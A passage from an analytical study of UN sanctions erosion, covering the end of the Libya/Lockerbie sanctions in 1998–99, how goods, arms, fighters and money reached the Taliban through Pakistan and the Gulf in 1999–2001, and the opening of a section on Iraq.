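On 24 August 1998 Britain and the United States offered to have the two suspects tried by a Scottish court in the Netherlands. Three Scottish judges would hear the case under Scottish law (Macdonald, *US, Britain respond to pressure on Libyan sanctions*, 1998). The Council endorsed the plan three days later in resolution 1192. *Assessment of the Work of the Security Council* (Permanent Mission of Slovenia to the UN, 1998) sets out the terms. Libya had to ensure that the men appeared in the Netherlands, and the Secretary-General would help arrange their safe transfer. The sanctions would be suspended as soon as he reported that the accused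 had arrived and that Libya had satisfied the French judicial authorities about the UTA bombing.

This changed how the sanctions would end as well as where the trial would be held. The sanctions would now be suspended automatically after the Secretary-General's report, without the further vote that had let any permanent member keep them in place. MEES's *UN Will Lift Sanctions As Soon As Libyan Suspects Handed Over* (1998) noted that the resolution, passed by 15 votes to none, also provided for additional measures against Libya if the suspects failed to appear.

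OAU members were to stop complying with both sanctions resolutions from September if Britain and the United States refused a trial in a neutral country by July. The Security Council held its July review on the second of the month, after receiving letters from the OAU, the Arab League, the Non-Aligned Movement and Libya. According to the Council's assessment for July, members could not agree that the conditions for lifting the sanctions existed. No offer of a neutral trial came that month. Read literally, the OAU's condition had been met, unless Britain and the United States' failure to agree to a neutral trial did not count as a refusal.

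The OAU wanted a trial in a neutral country, and Britain and the United States offered one a week before OAU members were due to begin defying the sanctions. The offer met the purpose of the OAU's condition, but the decision did not say what would happen if an offer came after the deadline but before September. Each government could therefore choose its own interpretation.

African governments were cautious at the UN. Kenya, Gabon and the Gambia, all OAU members, voted for resolution 1192, which reaffirmed that resolutions 748 and 883 remained in force. All 15 Council members then voted in October to extend the sanctions for another four months, according to MEES's *UN Extends Libyan Sanctions Again* (1998). When Mugabe landed in Tripoli in November, Libyan television linked his visit to the OAU's decision to stop honouring "unjust sanctions", without mentioning the condition attached to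 that decision. The Mail & Guardian's own summary of the decision also left out the condition.

Compaoré did not have to wait for the September deadline to fly in July, because the OAU had already exempted its own statutory business with immediate effect and he could say that he was travelling on it as chairman. Later visitors could perhaps have said that their peace talks were OAU business too. The exemption did not protect any of them under UN law. In resolution 748, the UN Security Council (1992) had called on all states and international organizations, including the OAU, to act strictly in accordance with its terms regardless of other international agreements.

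The presidents who flew to Tripoli in the autumn and winter had more immediate reasons than the OAU's timetable. War had broken out in the Congo in August. Uganda and Rwanda supported the rebels, while Zimbabwe, Angola, Namibia and Chad supported Kabila. Libya offered in September to help settle the conflict, and a journalist in Burkina Faso told IRIN that Libya was also paying for the Chadian troops reportedly sent to the Congo. Kabila needed allies and money, and Museveni had good reason to find out what Gaddafi was promising his enemy. Museveni arrived the day after Kabila left, and solidarity with Libya does not explain very well why leaders on opposite sides of a war would both visit.

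The presidents could have travelled lawfully by landing in a neighbouring country and driving, as Mandela had done the year before. But the drive was long, and by late 1998 a head of state who flew directly faced at most a mention in a statement to the press. Some of these flights may therefore have been more for convenience than protest.

The Independent later described African leaders' private jets crowding the airport at Sirte for a meeting of a group of Saharan states that Gaddafi had founded. It suggested that some of the visitors might be after funding. The meeting probably took place in April 1999, after the sanctions were suspended, so it is not evidence of defiance, but it does suggest that Gaddafi could attract presidents even when visiting him broke no ban.

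### What the flights changed

The presidents' flights brought visitors and television coverage to Libya but no regular trade. Libya had been free to sell oil, its main source of income, throughout, so the flights did not add to that income. The arms embargo, the freeze on some of its foreign assets and the bans on aircraft, spare parts and certain oil equipment stayed in force until April 1999.

The state of Libya's airline shows how little had changed. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Libyan airline returns* (1999), Libyan Arab Airlines had 12 planes, two of which had stood in Cairo since 1992. The head of its Cairo office said the other ten had flown domestic routes, the fleet had been inadequately maintained, and the sanctions had cost the company $3 billion in lost business. Spread over seven years, that is about $430 million a year, compared with the nearly $10 billion Libya earned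 from oil in 1997. The airline had an interest in giving a high estimate.

Gaddafi needed only one neighbour to accept regular Libyan flights, and Egypt was the obvious candidate. Mubarak visited Gaddafi often, but he asked the sanctions committee's permission to fly, and the two Libyan airliners in Cairo stayed on the ground. The Libyan airline's president was still examining how to resume international services when he spoke to reporters in April 1999. Visits by half a dozen presidents had not ended the flight ban for ordinary Libyans.

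So the share of Libya's relevant trade that the coalition had cut, $S$ in the measure introduced earlier, barely changed. But $T$, the time Libya expected the sanctions to last, may have fallen, because each unpunished flight gave Libya another reason to think the ban would erode. The visits also eased Libya's diplomatic isolation, which had hurt a ruler who wanted to be a continental statesman.

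Libya itself kept challenging the ban until the end. On 18 March 1999 a Libyan plane, which the authorities called the "Plane of Defiance", left Tripoli for Saudi Arabia with 125 pilgrims, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Libyans break air sanctions* (1999). As in earlier years, the pilgrims had a lawful alternative, since the sanctions committee had confirmed in February that it would keep considering pilgrimage flights case by case. The UN had announced the same procedure for other humanitarian flights.

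Eighteen days later, on 5 April, Libya handed over the suspects. The United Nations (1999) records that the measures in both resolutions were suspended at two o'clock that afternoon, as soon as the Council received the Secretary-General's letter. In July, IPS's *US Resists Move to Lift UN Sanctions* (1999) reported that African diplomats were leading an effort to lift the sanctions permanently and that the American ambassador was resisting, on the grounds that Libya had not met all the requirements. The flights gave African governments no way to overcome an American veto.

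### Why the two sides settled

Robert Black, a Scottish law professor, argues in *UN Lockerbie sanctions against Libya crumble* (2015) that the OAU's decision, along with similar resolutions from the Arab League, the Organisation of the Islamic Conference and the Non-Aligned Movement, induced Britain and the United States to accept a neutral venue for the trial. He had proposed such a trial himself, and according to his *International pressure led UK and USA to agree to neutral venue trial* (2015), Libya and the suspects' lawyers had accepted his plan four years and seven months before the two governments made their offer. He therefore knows the case in detail, but he also has a stake in concluding that the two governments should have listened earlier.

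The sequence of events supports him. For years Britain and the United States had insisted on a trial in Scotland or America. In June the OAU set a deadline, and in August the two governments conceded its one condition for complying with the sanctions. According to the Slovenian mission, many Council members remarked at the time that the plan matched an option that the OAU and the other organisations had been advocating.

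Some evidence also suggests that London and Washington worried about open dissent. Black reproduces a March 1998 news item in which diplomats said the two governments, trying to head off a public debate on Libya, had asked UN lawyers whether the sanctions review had to finish that week. A deadline that close would have left too little time to arrange a debate. The debate went ahead on 20 March and showed how little support they had.

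"Forced" is too strong a word. At the time of the offer, MEES had reported only three African leaders flying in without permission, and the OAU's wider defiance had not begun. If African pressure produced the offer, the threat of wider defiance in September mattered more than the flights. Black cites no British or American official, memoir or government paper to show that ministers acted because of the OAU. Arranging for a Scottish court to sit in the Netherlands must also have taken some time, and officials may have started before the summit.

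On 7 August, bombs at the American embassies in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam killed more than 260 people, and on the 20th American forces struck targets in Sudan and Afghanistan. The United States now wanted African and Arab governments to help catch the bombers, and giving way on the Lockerbie trial might have made them more willing. The American and British governments are unlikely to have designed the whole trial plan in the 17 days between the bombings and its announcement, but they could have brought the announcement forward.

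Black's argument may explain why Britain and the United States made the offer, but it does not explain why Libya surrendered two of its citizens seven months later. If African defiance was destroying the sanctions, Libya could have waited for them to collapse.

Another explanation is that the sanctions were hurting Libya and Gaddafi wanted to end its isolation. Libya claimed that its losses were high. In December 1998, while the terms of the trial were still under discussion, its ambassador to the UN circulated its eighth comprehensive report on them, Dorda's *Damage caused by the implementation of Security Council resolutions 748 (1992)* (1998). A UN mission had visited Libya in December 1997 to examine conditions there. Its report (United Nations, 1998) lists visits to Tripoli airport, a children's hospital, a kidney centre, an agricultural aviation company and a livestock project, which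 suggests that Libya wanted outsiders to see harm well beyond its airline. Because Libya was seeking relief, its claims are weak evidence of its total losses, but they show which complaints it thought worth making.

Libya's behaviour is better evidence than its accounts that the flight ban mattered to it. For years it had worked and used political favours to break the ban, the sanction that most visibly cut it off from the world. Within two days of the suspension, its airline's president was touring Arab capitals to prepare for new services.

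The timing is a problem for this explanation. The sanctions had been costing Libya money since 1992, and by Black's account it had been willing to accept a trial in a neutral country since early 1994. It was Britain and the United States that changed their position on this in 1998. The costs can help explain why Libya surrendered the suspects once it got the terms it had asked for, but not why it got those terms that August.

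Most of the events fit the explanation that each side moved because the coalition was weakening but had not yet collapsed. In August 1998 Britain and the United States still had bargaining power because the sanctions were legally binding, the two countries could veto any resolution to end them, and Egypt was still asking for permission to fly. They had reason to expect less bargaining power by the following summer. By giving way on the location of the trial, they turned a Council that had been openly divided in March into one that unanimously reaffirmed the sanctions.

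Libya found the offer hard to refuse because it had proposed much the same thing itself. If it had backed out, governments that had defended it by saying it accepted a fair trial abroad would have lost their best argument. Libya also had a promise that the sanctions would be suspended automatically, and friendly presidents could not supply the aircraft parts or unfreeze the money.

Under the earlier condition for holding out, $V > kT$, if erosion cuts the expected duration $T$ from 60 months to 30 and the monthly cost $k$ stays the same, the most that the senders can extract falls by half. They can still get a deal by asking for something the target is less reluctant to concede. A trial in the Netherlands was plausibly such a demand, because handing the men to a court in a neutral country was less humiliating for Gaddafi than sending them to Scotland.

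This account also has a weakness, since flights to Libya became more frequent after the offer. If Libya was watching for signs that the coalition was collapsing, the flights should have encouraged it to wait. Perhaps it did wait for a while, which would help to explain the seven months, but reports from the time point more towards bargaining over the trial itself. *UN reinstates Libya sanctions* (Mail & Guardian, 1998) reports that in October a Libyan letter restated reservations about the plan, and the British ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, tried to reassure Libya about the proceedings. The UN Security Council's assessment for October adds that Libya was receiving clarifications through the Secretary-General's office and that there had been some progress.

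Mediators probably also mattered in those months. When the leaders of the Organization of African Unity (OAU) met again in July 1999, they paid special tribute to Mandela, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia and Compaoré. Their *Decision on the Crisis between the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* also praised all the African leaders who had worked to carry out the "letter and spirit" of the 1998 decision. The OAU was thus claiming credit for both its defiance and its diplomacy.

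No participant's testimony supports the idea that the two sides struck a bargain as both watched the coalition weaken. The idea is inferred, with hindsight, from the order of events. British and American government papers from June to August 1998 could test it. If they show that ministers had settled on a Dutch venue before the OAU met, Black's argument is much weaker and the OAU's deadline was at most a reason to hurry. If they show that ministers were watching the September deadline closely, then a threat by governments with little economic power changed the terms of a dispute that six years of sanctions had not resolved.

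## The Taliban, 1999 to 2001: trade and money through Pakistan and the Gulf

The Taliban, an Islamist movement that took Kabul in 1996 and came to control about 90 percent of Afghanistan, were sheltering Osama bin Laden, whom American prosecutors had charged over the embassy bombings of August 1998. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) recognised them as a government. African governments had announced that they would stop applying UN sanctions on Libya, but no government did the same for the UN sanctions on the Taliban. Pakistan, the Taliban's main backer, told the Security Council in June 2001 that it was complying. Yet goods, fuel, money and, by most accounts, ammunition kept reaching the Taliban. Some of these supplies broke the sanctions, but many were legal because the Council had never banned them.

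### What the resolutions banned

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted its first sanctions on the Taliban on 15 October 1999 (United Nations, *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden*, 1999). Even China, a staunch opponent of sanctions, voted for them, according to Inter Press Service. *Resolution 1267* (1999) gave the Taliban until 14 November to hand over bin Laden. They refused, so a flight ban and an asset freeze took effect, but these covered only aircraft and funds that the sanctions committee had designated.

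The United States and Russia sponsored a second, wider set of sanctions in December 2000. The UN Security Council passed it by 13 votes to none, with China and Malaysia abstaining, according to the Arms Control Association (2001), an American research group. *Resolution 1333* (2000) obliged states to stop supplying arms, military equipment and spare parts to Taliban territory, stop giving military training and advice, and withdraw any officials advising the Taliban on military matters. States also had to close the offices of the Taliban and of Ariana, the Afghan national airline, refuse all flights to or from Taliban territory, freeze bin Laden's money and block sales of acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin.

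These new measures took effect on 19 January 2001 and would lapse after twelve months unless the Council extended them. A single veto could therefore end the arms embargo, whereas a veto could prolong the sanctions on Libya. The 1999 measures against the Taliban, however, had no expiry date.

Neither resolution banned ordinary trade. States could also still legally recognize the Taliban, since the Council only "urged" those with diplomatic ties to cut the staff at Taliban missions.

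Sources disagree about whether the UN sanctions covered fuel. Human Rights Watch, which spent two years researching military aid to both sides of the Afghan war, refers in its *Summary and Recommendations* to UN sanctions on "arms and fuel", but neither resolution mentions fuel. *Summary and Recommendations* also reports that UN experts wanted "urgent consideration" of a ban on aircraft turbine fuel and on special fluids for armoured vehicles, which makes little sense if fuel was already under embargo. Lederer's Associated Press report, *UN Panel Accuses Taliban* (2001), also describes fuel as something the experts wanted to add. Human Rights Watch probably worded its summary loosely, as it did when it wrote that the Council had banned foreign travel by senior Taliban officials, which the Council had only urged states to restrict.

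Diesel for trucks and generators was lawful cargo, though the term "military equipment" might have been stretched to cover tank lubricant. The Council could have restricted fuel fairly easily, because it reached the Taliban through only two crossing points from Pakistan and one from Turkmenistan, according to Human Rights Watch. The head of the UN experts told the Council that it could ban the fuels that military and relief aircraft both used without grounding relief flights, by letting those flights apply for permission.

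The wording on money left another gap. Resolution 1267 required states to keep frozen funds, and other funds "so designated", from reaching the Taliban. The phrase "so designated" most naturally limited the ban to money that the committee had listed. Without it, a Pakistani haulier who paid a toll at a Taliban checkpoint would have broken the sanctions. When the Council targeted bin Laden in resolution 1333, it left the phrase out, so states had to prevent any payment that would benefit him or his associates.

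| Supply or support | Status under the two resolutions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary goods by road | Coverage gap |
| Tolls paid to the Taliban | Coverage gap, on the more natural reading |
| Fuel by road | Coverage gap, with some doubt about military lubricants |
| Arms and ammunition | Lawful under UN sanctions until 19 January 2001, then a breach |
| Military advisers and trainers | Lawful under UN sanctions until 19 January 2001, then a breach |
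| Volunteer fighters crossing the border | Largely a coverage gap |
| Donations to the Taliban | A breach only where the committee had designated the funds |
| Donations to bin Laden | A breach from 19 January 2001 |
| Flights by designated Taliban aircraft | A breach from 14 November 1999 unless the committee approved them |
| Diplomatic recognition | Lawful throughout |

Opium fits neither category well. The drug treaties already outlawed the trade, and the Council demanded that the Taliban end it, but the sanctions themselves blocked only acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin.

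### The transit trade

Afghanistan is landlocked, and a 1950 agreement with Pakistan lets it import goods through the port of Karachi without paying Pakistani duty. Recknagel (2001), reporting from Rawalpindi for the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, described how traders used this agreement to supply Pakistan's own bazaars.

1. A Pakistani import company ordered televisions, radios, fans or air conditioners by the container in Dubai. Factories in Japan and China had made most of them.
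2. The company named Afghanistan as the destination, so the container passed through Karachi duty-free.
3. A truck carried the sealed container across the border, and the Taliban taxed it.
4. In an Afghan border town, traders unpacked the goods and smuggled them back into Pakistan. Some went on to Central Asia instead.
5. Shopkeepers in Pakistan sold them for less than domestic products. A smuggled Japanese television cost nearly $75 less than the same model made under licence in Pakistan.

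The first three steps were legal. The fourth broke Pakistani customs law but not the UN sanctions. Everybody involved could see that the paperwork was false, because importers were still shipping large numbers of television sets declared as bound for Afghanistan, where the Taliban had banned watching television.

This trade predated the sanctions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan's Support of the Taliban*, trucking cartels based in the Pakistani border towns of Quetta and Chaman reportedly backed the Taliban's first big operation in October 1994. Rival warlords had been fighting over the roads, and the Taliban offered to secure the routes. Duties on trucks then became the Taliban's most important official source of income. The sanctions did not cover this trade, so its continuation after 1999 was not a case of erosion.

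A World Bank study estimated that the Taliban earned $75 million in 1997 from taxing the smuggling trade with Pakistan. Writers have repeated the figure ever since, but it remains one estimate for one year. Mansfield (2022), a study of Afghan border crossings, takes it from a paper by Barnett Rubin, an American specialist on Afghanistan. Ahmed Rashid, a Pakistani journalist who wrote a book on the Taliban, gave a similar number when he told Recknagel that smuggling taxes supplied 60 to 70 percent of an annual war budget of $100 million. He put opium taxes at 30 to 40 percent and direct aid from Pakistan's government at 5 to 10 percent. These ranges are rough, since their upper ends add up to 120 percent. Rashid may well have known the World Bank's figure, so his estimate may not be independent of it.

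The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, cites a World Bank estimate that traders smuggled $2.5 billion of goods a year between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Official trade in 1997 was $48 million. If the Bank's estimates are about right, the Taliban took roughly 3 percent of the goods' value. Farhan Bokhari, a correspondent for the Financial Times, used 40 percent as a typical Pakistani customs duty. Even after paying for haulage and bribes, an importer who routed a container through Afghanistan could undercut one who paid duty at Karachi.

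Pakistan's treasury lost far more than the Taliban gained. Human Rights Watch puts the lost customs revenue at at least $800 million over the three years after 1992. Bokhari calculates a loss of about $1 billion a year, or about $13 for every dollar the Taliban collected. A senior Pakistani tax official estimated nearly $2 billion, including sales tax. The two larger figures are probably too high, since Pakistanis would have bought fewer televisions at the full price.

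So Pakistan's government had a strong financial reason to stop the trade even without UN pressure. It made small changes, such as removing car parts from the list of goods that could travel duty-free, but never seriously tried to stop it. The treasury lost revenue, but the people who profited were able to protect the business. Truckers had political influence. Traders paid officials in the two border provinces to let the smugglers' markets operate, and those officials also made money selling permits to export food and fuel to Taliban areas. A local journalist told Human Rights Watch that army officers posted to the border acquired so many belongings that they needed a convoy to move them. Compensation under Article 50 would not have helped much, because it would have gone to the treasury, which already stood to gain from enforcement.

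Pakistan also had a more respectable reason to let the trade continue. It already hosted two million registered Afghan refugees and perhaps as many unregistered ones, and officials feared that cutting off Afghans' income would send more. This was a serious concern during a drought that threatened some areas with famine, but it was a better argument for letting food through than televisions. Little besides fuel and food stayed in Afghanistan, according to the Center for Public Integrity, so the Council might have cut the Taliban's toll revenue by restricting the transit of electronics while leaving essential supplies alone. Border families who lived from smuggling would still have suffered, and traders would have sent some of the goods by other routes.

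Dubai's part in this trade was mostly lawful. Rubin told Recknagel that Afghanistan seemed to have become the UAE's second-largest trading partner, even though it was at war and had almost no consumer economy. Much of that trade was presumably in goods recorded as Afghan imports but sold in Pakistan. A ban on the transit of electronics would therefore have taken business from merchants in Dubai as well as hauliers in Quetta.

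### Arms and fighters from Pakistan

There is good evidence that Pakistan broke the arms embargo, but poor evidence of how much it supplied. Human Rights Watch reported that in April and May 2001 as many as thirty trucks a day were crossing the border from Pakistan, and that some of the convoys carried artillery shells, tank rounds and rocket-propelled grenades. It called such deliveries a direct violation of the sanctions. Its sources were people in Pakistan and Afghanistan, whom it left unnamed to protect them. It also admitted that it could describe Iranian and Russian supplies to the Taliban's opponents in more detail than Pakistan's supplies to the Taliban.

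Thirty trucks would have been hard to pick out on the two main roads from Pakistan, which could together carry 32,000 metric tons a day, according to a UN study from the late 1990s that Human Rights Watch cites. If each truck held ten tons, the thirty would have used about 1 percent of that capacity.

The transit agreement also gave arms dealers some cover. Diplomats told Human Rights Watch in 1999 that Pakistani companies, some of them employing former officers of the country's military intelligence service, the ISI, had buying teams in Dubai and Hong Kong. The munitions came to Karachi in sealed containers and went on to Afghanistan by truck without inspection, as televisions did. The Taliban liked buying this way because the ISI supplied large amounts of ammunition and fuel only for operations it had approved. No UN arms embargo existed in 1999. Once one took effect on 19 January 2001,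 anyone who continued this trade was in breach of it, and Pakistan had a duty to stop them.

The UN's Committee of Experts gives some support to the claim that arms were still arriving. Its 19-page report, which the Secretary-General sent to the Council with the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 May 2001 from the Secretary-General* (2001), covers the arms embargo, the training camps, drugs and the Taliban's finances. According to the UN Security Council's record, Iran's ambassador told the Council that the experts had described a "continual supply of arms and ammunition to the Taliban" and had dismissed the claim that the Taliban were relying on old stocks. Iran was arming the Taliban's opponents and wanted Pakistan exposed, but every delegate had the report in front of them, so the ambassador is unlikely to have invented its findings.

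The experts had only sixty days, and the chairman of the sanctions committee reminded the Council that their task did not include investigating or establishing responsibility. Geography still points to Pakistan. Iran, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan were hostile to the Taliban, and China's short border with Afghanistan crossed nearly uninhabited mountains. That left Turkmenistan and Pakistan, and only Pakistan had a long record of arming Afghan factions.

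In November 2000, before the embargo began, the Secretary-General wrote that outsiders appeared to be helping the Taliban with planning and logistics, and that many of their foreign fighters came from Pakistani religious schools. American diplomats had also asked Pakistan for assurances that it had not helped the Taliban capture the northern town of Taloqan that September. The attackers had opened with a long artillery barrage, done much of their fighting at night and stopped in good order once the town fell, none of which was typical of the Taliban. This earlier evidence cannot prove a breach of the embargo, but it makes it less likely that the ammunition convoys of the following spring were purely private business.

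Pakistan's interior minister said in May 2001 that the country gave the Taliban neither weapons nor money, and in June its ambassador told the Council that he "categorically rejected the baseless allegations" in the experts' report, according to the UN's record. Pakistan had an obvious interest in denying this support, and Rashid's estimate of direct aid from Islamabad contradicts the claim about money. The denials do show that Pakistan was not prepared to defy the Council openly. The ambassador called sanctions unjust and said there were no smart ones, "only dumb ones", but in the same speech he promised that Pakistan would continue to obey them.

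He objected in particular to an embargo on only one side of a civil war. It left Iran and Russia legally free to arm the United Front, the alliance fighting the Taliban, but barred Pakistan from arming the Taliban. Human Rights Watch also wanted an embargo on both sides, because both had committed atrocities. But it warned that such an embargo, if weakly enforced, would help the Taliban, because the United Front's supply routes were fewer and easier to watch.

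Fighters were harder to classify under the sanctions than shells. A retired senior Pakistani officer claimed that Pakistanis in units organised by political parties made up to 30 percent of the Taliban's fighting strength. In July 1999 Human Rights Watch saw recruits crossing freely by truck and bus at Torkham, a main border post. Captured volunteers said that Pakistani officials had checked other travellers' documents but not theirs, so the officials were clearly able to control the crossing and chose not to. Resolution 1333 banned military training and assistance but not recruits. It ordered states to withdraw their own advisers, but they only had to ask other citizens who were advising the Taliban to leave. A student who arrived by bus to fight was therefore probably not in breach of the sanctions, although a Pakistani officer who drilled volunteers near Kabul in February 2001 was.

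### Saudi money and the 1998 break

Saudi Arabia became involved with the Taliban through Pakistan. Prince Turki al-Faisal, the head of Saudi intelligence, travelled to Pakistan in July 1996, and shortly afterwards Saudi Arabia became the movement's main financial supporter, according to Human Rights Watch. It paid for the Taliban's religious police, which became the most powerful agency in an otherwise poor administration. Western journalists also saw transport planes they identified as Saudi delivering ammunition at Kandahar in 1996. In June 1998 the prince reportedly met Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader, and promised money to buy off enemy commanders that summer.

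Relations cooled after the embassy bombings in August. The United States pressed Saudi Arabia to end its support because the Taliban were sheltering bin Laden, and official aid reportedly stopped. The UN did not impose any sanctions on the Taliban until more than a year later, so Saudi Arabia was neither breaching sanctions when it gave aid nor complying with them when it stopped. Pressure from one ally had ended aid from the Taliban's largest donor without a UN resolution, but Saudi Arabia continued to recognize the Taliban for three more years.

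Western intelligence sources told Human Rights Watch that Saudi Arabia had offered the Taliban as much as $400 million for bin Laden, and that the offer had divided their leaders. This claim deserves caution because the sources were anonymous and the offer was secret. If it is true, the Taliban turned down about four times Rashid's estimate of their annual war budget, and more than five years of income from the transit trade at the World Bank's figure of $75 million a year. The value $V$ that they placed on sheltering bin Laden would then have been so high that closing the biggest gap in the sanctions might not have changed their minds, though it could still have left them with less to spend on the war.

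Bin Laden was also valuable to the Taliban. He was thought to pay them for protection even after Saudi authorities froze much of his fortune, and he reportedly paid for a unit of 400 foreign fighters that led assaults on their behalf.

Private Saudi donors also kept giving after the official money stopped. Some supported the Taliban's cause directly, and others gave to charities, which may have passed on part of the money for military use. In a passage quoted by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the 9/11 Commission (2004) concluded that Saudi leaders had cooperated with American diplomacy aimed at the Taliban or Pakistan. But the commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, also concluded that al-Qaeda, bin Laden's organisation, raised money in the kingdom from individuals and through charities. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in an article on a report about bin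 Laden's years in Afghanistan, likewise attributes his strong financial position there to Saudi and other financiers.

These findings concern bin Laden's money and do not show how much reached the Taliban's budget. The law also treated the two differently. From January 2001 Saudi Arabia had to stop any donation that would directly or indirectly benefit bin Laden, but a gift to a Taliban school or ministry was a breach only if the committee had designated the funds.

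Donors could also use hawala, an informal system for sending money. A customer hands cash to a dealer in Dubai, the dealer tells a partner in Kandahar to pay out the same sum, and the two settle their accounts later, sometimes by shipping goods. No money crosses a border at the time and no bank handles the payment, so freezing bank accounts does little to stop it. Without bank records, nobody can say with confidence how much the Taliban received this way. Any donors and dealers who hid payments to bin Laden in 2001 were evading the sanctions, but their governments may not have known enough to stop them.

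### Ariana and the pilgrimage flights

The flight ban did the most to cut the Taliban's lawful link with the UAE. When the UN Security Council adopted it in October 1999, Ariana flew abroad only to the UAE, so the ban closed the airline's last regular foreign route. From January 2001, states also had to refuse foreign airlines' flights to and from Taliban territory.

Unlike Gaddafi, the Taliban asked for permission to fly pilgrims to Mecca. On 16 January 2001 the sanctions committee authorised 102 round trips for 13,600 pilgrims from Kabul and Kandahar to Jeddah, with refuelling stops at Sharjah in the UAE, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1267 (1999)* (2002). Inspectors had to check the aircraft at departure, in Sharjah and on arrival. The committee later approved 33 more trips, and another 20 by Air Kazakhstan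 on Ariana's behalf.

These terms were more generous than Libya's, because the committee let the banned airline itself fly. The committee also approved a payment to the civil aviation ministry in Kabul from navigation charges that an airline association had collected from foreign carriers. It agreed in principle to refund the cost of the diesel that Afghan airports had used between November 1999 and July 2000. These exemptions were not erosion, though a UAE official who saw Ariana's planes land at Sharjah week after week might reasonably have thought that the ban had weakened.

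There were illegal flights too, and the Iranian ambassador praised the experts for calling for an end to them. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that Ariana could carry arms, but thought that inspecting its planes would deal with this with less harm to civilians than banning them.

### Twenty-two months without monitors

When the first sanctions took effect in November 1999, the committee had nobody to investigate breaches. It relied on reports from governments and on what UN staff could gather from them and from public sources. Pakistan was among the states best placed to see supplies going to the Taliban, but it was also accused of sending them.

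Resolution 1333 did not immediately set up monitoring of the arms embargo. The Council already had the Angola panel as a model, but for Afghanistan it only asked five experts to recommend how to monitor the embargo. They started work on 19 March 2001, two months after the embargo took effect. In May they proposed teams of customs, border and counter-terrorism specialists in each neighbouring country, under a new UN office. UN News reported that they wanted the office to be in Vienna.

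The Council debated the plan on 5 June. Almost everybody supported it, but with conditions. Russia and the United States wanted the office in New York. The United States preferred to pay for it through a trust fund, while France preferred the regular UN budget because donors to a fund might stop giving. China asked what monitors would do on its frozen, empty stretch of border. Iran said the teams must respect its sovereign rights, and Pakistan opposed any system that would "unjustly discriminate" against it.

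Pakistan's objection mattered most because the teams could not work on its side of the border without its consent. The French ambassador argued that the Council had to take the neighbours' assurances at face value. Accepting them was probably necessary to get the monitors in, but the monitors' job would be to check whether they were true.

On 30 July the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1363. According to UN News' *Afghanistan* (2001), it provided for a monitoring group of up to five experts in New York and a support team of fifteen to help Afghanistan's neighbours and other states. According to RFE/RL, the committee's chairman admitted three days later that not all the neighbours supported the plan, though several ambassadors had told him they would cooperate. Pakistan also promised to cooperate.

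The Secretary-General was supposed to set all this up within thirty days. He appointed the five experts on 18 September, twenty-two months after the first sanctions took effect and a week after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States. He then had to replace three of them who became unable to serve. The experts reported on 14 January 2002, after the Taliban had lost power and five days before the arms embargo was due to lapse.

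Governments' own monitoring was no better. The Council had asked every state to report by February 2001 on how it was applying the new measures. Forty-six had reported by early April, and 64, about a third of the UN's members, by the end of October.

Earlier monitoring might not have stopped the supplies. Inspectors at two roads and three fuel points could have documented them, and Pakistan, which insisted it was obeying the sanctions, was somewhat sensitive to embarrassment. But it had already faced public criticism from the Secretary-General and a formal American complaint. The Taliban may also have doubted that giving up bin Laden would now satisfy anyone. The day after the vote, Rashid told Recknagel that the UN measures reflected a growing belief that only disabling the Taliban could solve the Afghan crisis.

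### After 11 September 2001

Within days of the September 11 attacks, American officials gave Pakistan a list of demands that included cutting off fuel shipments to the Taliban and stopping recruits from crossing the border. The UN Security Council had never banned the shipments or the movement of recruits. General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's military ruler, agreed to the demands. The UAE withdrew its recognition of the Taliban on 22 September and Saudi Arabia did so three days later, but Pakistan let the Taliban's embassy in Islamabad stay open until November.

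The United States brought this about without new UN sanctions on the Taliban. It was preparing for war and made clear that it would treat Pakistan as an enemy if Pakistan sided with the Taliban. It also lifted some of its own sanctions on Pakistan in return for help. In two years, the Security Council had not penalized Pakistan for supplying the Taliban or rewarded it for stopping.

Pakistan had responded to threats of this kind before. In 1994 the United States nearly listed it as a supporter of terrorism, which would have ended the international aid and lending that financed two-thirds of its budget. That year Pakistan changed its policy of open military support for Gulbuddin Hikmatyar, its favoured Afghan commander. In 1998, after Taliban forces killed Iranian diplomats and Iran massed troops on the border, a Western diplomat noticed that the Taliban were suddenly fighting less skilfully.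 According to Human Rights Watch, he attributed this to Pakistan withdrawing its advisers to calm the crisis.

The diplomat's story rests on inference, since an army can do badly for many reasons. The 1994 episode is better documented but less encouraging than it looks, because Pakistan dropped one client and within months was supporting another, the Taliban. Pressure seems to have worked when it was large and immediate, and to have changed Pakistan's support for particular groups more readily than its wish for a friendly government in Kabul.

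Even in 2001 the change was not immediate. Western and Pakistani officials reportedly said later that arms were still crossing the Khyber Pass to the Taliban in October, after Musharraf had agreed to stop them and American bombing had begun. If that is right, either he could not control his intelligence service in those weeks or he was waiting to see who would win. The sanctions committee held no substantive formal meetings in the last quarter of the year. On 14 December it told the Council that its maps of Taliban territory were obsolete or soon would be, and reminded all states that they were still forbidden to help the Taliban.

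## Iraq, 1990 to 2003: border trade and the return of flights to Baghdad

The Security Council sanctioned Iraq for invading Kuwait in August 1990. It kept the sanctions after the 1991 war to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. The case is useful for studying how coalitions erode because this one began almost complete, with more than 150 countries in support, and because investigators could read the Iraqi government's records after the American-led invasion of 2003.

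Resolution 661 barred every state from buying Iraqi goods and from selling Iraq most commodities. Iraq's output per person fell from $2,304 in 1989 to $495 in 1995, according to the September 2004 report of the Iraq Survey Group, a mostly American team under Charles Duelfer that looked for Iraq's weapons after the invasion. In principle, Iraq could end the sanctions by disarming. But as Lopez and Cortright (2004) recount in *Containing Iraq*, the United States refused to ease them in return for partial compliance. This gave Iraq a reason to try to weaken the coalition instead.

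### Oil for the neighbours

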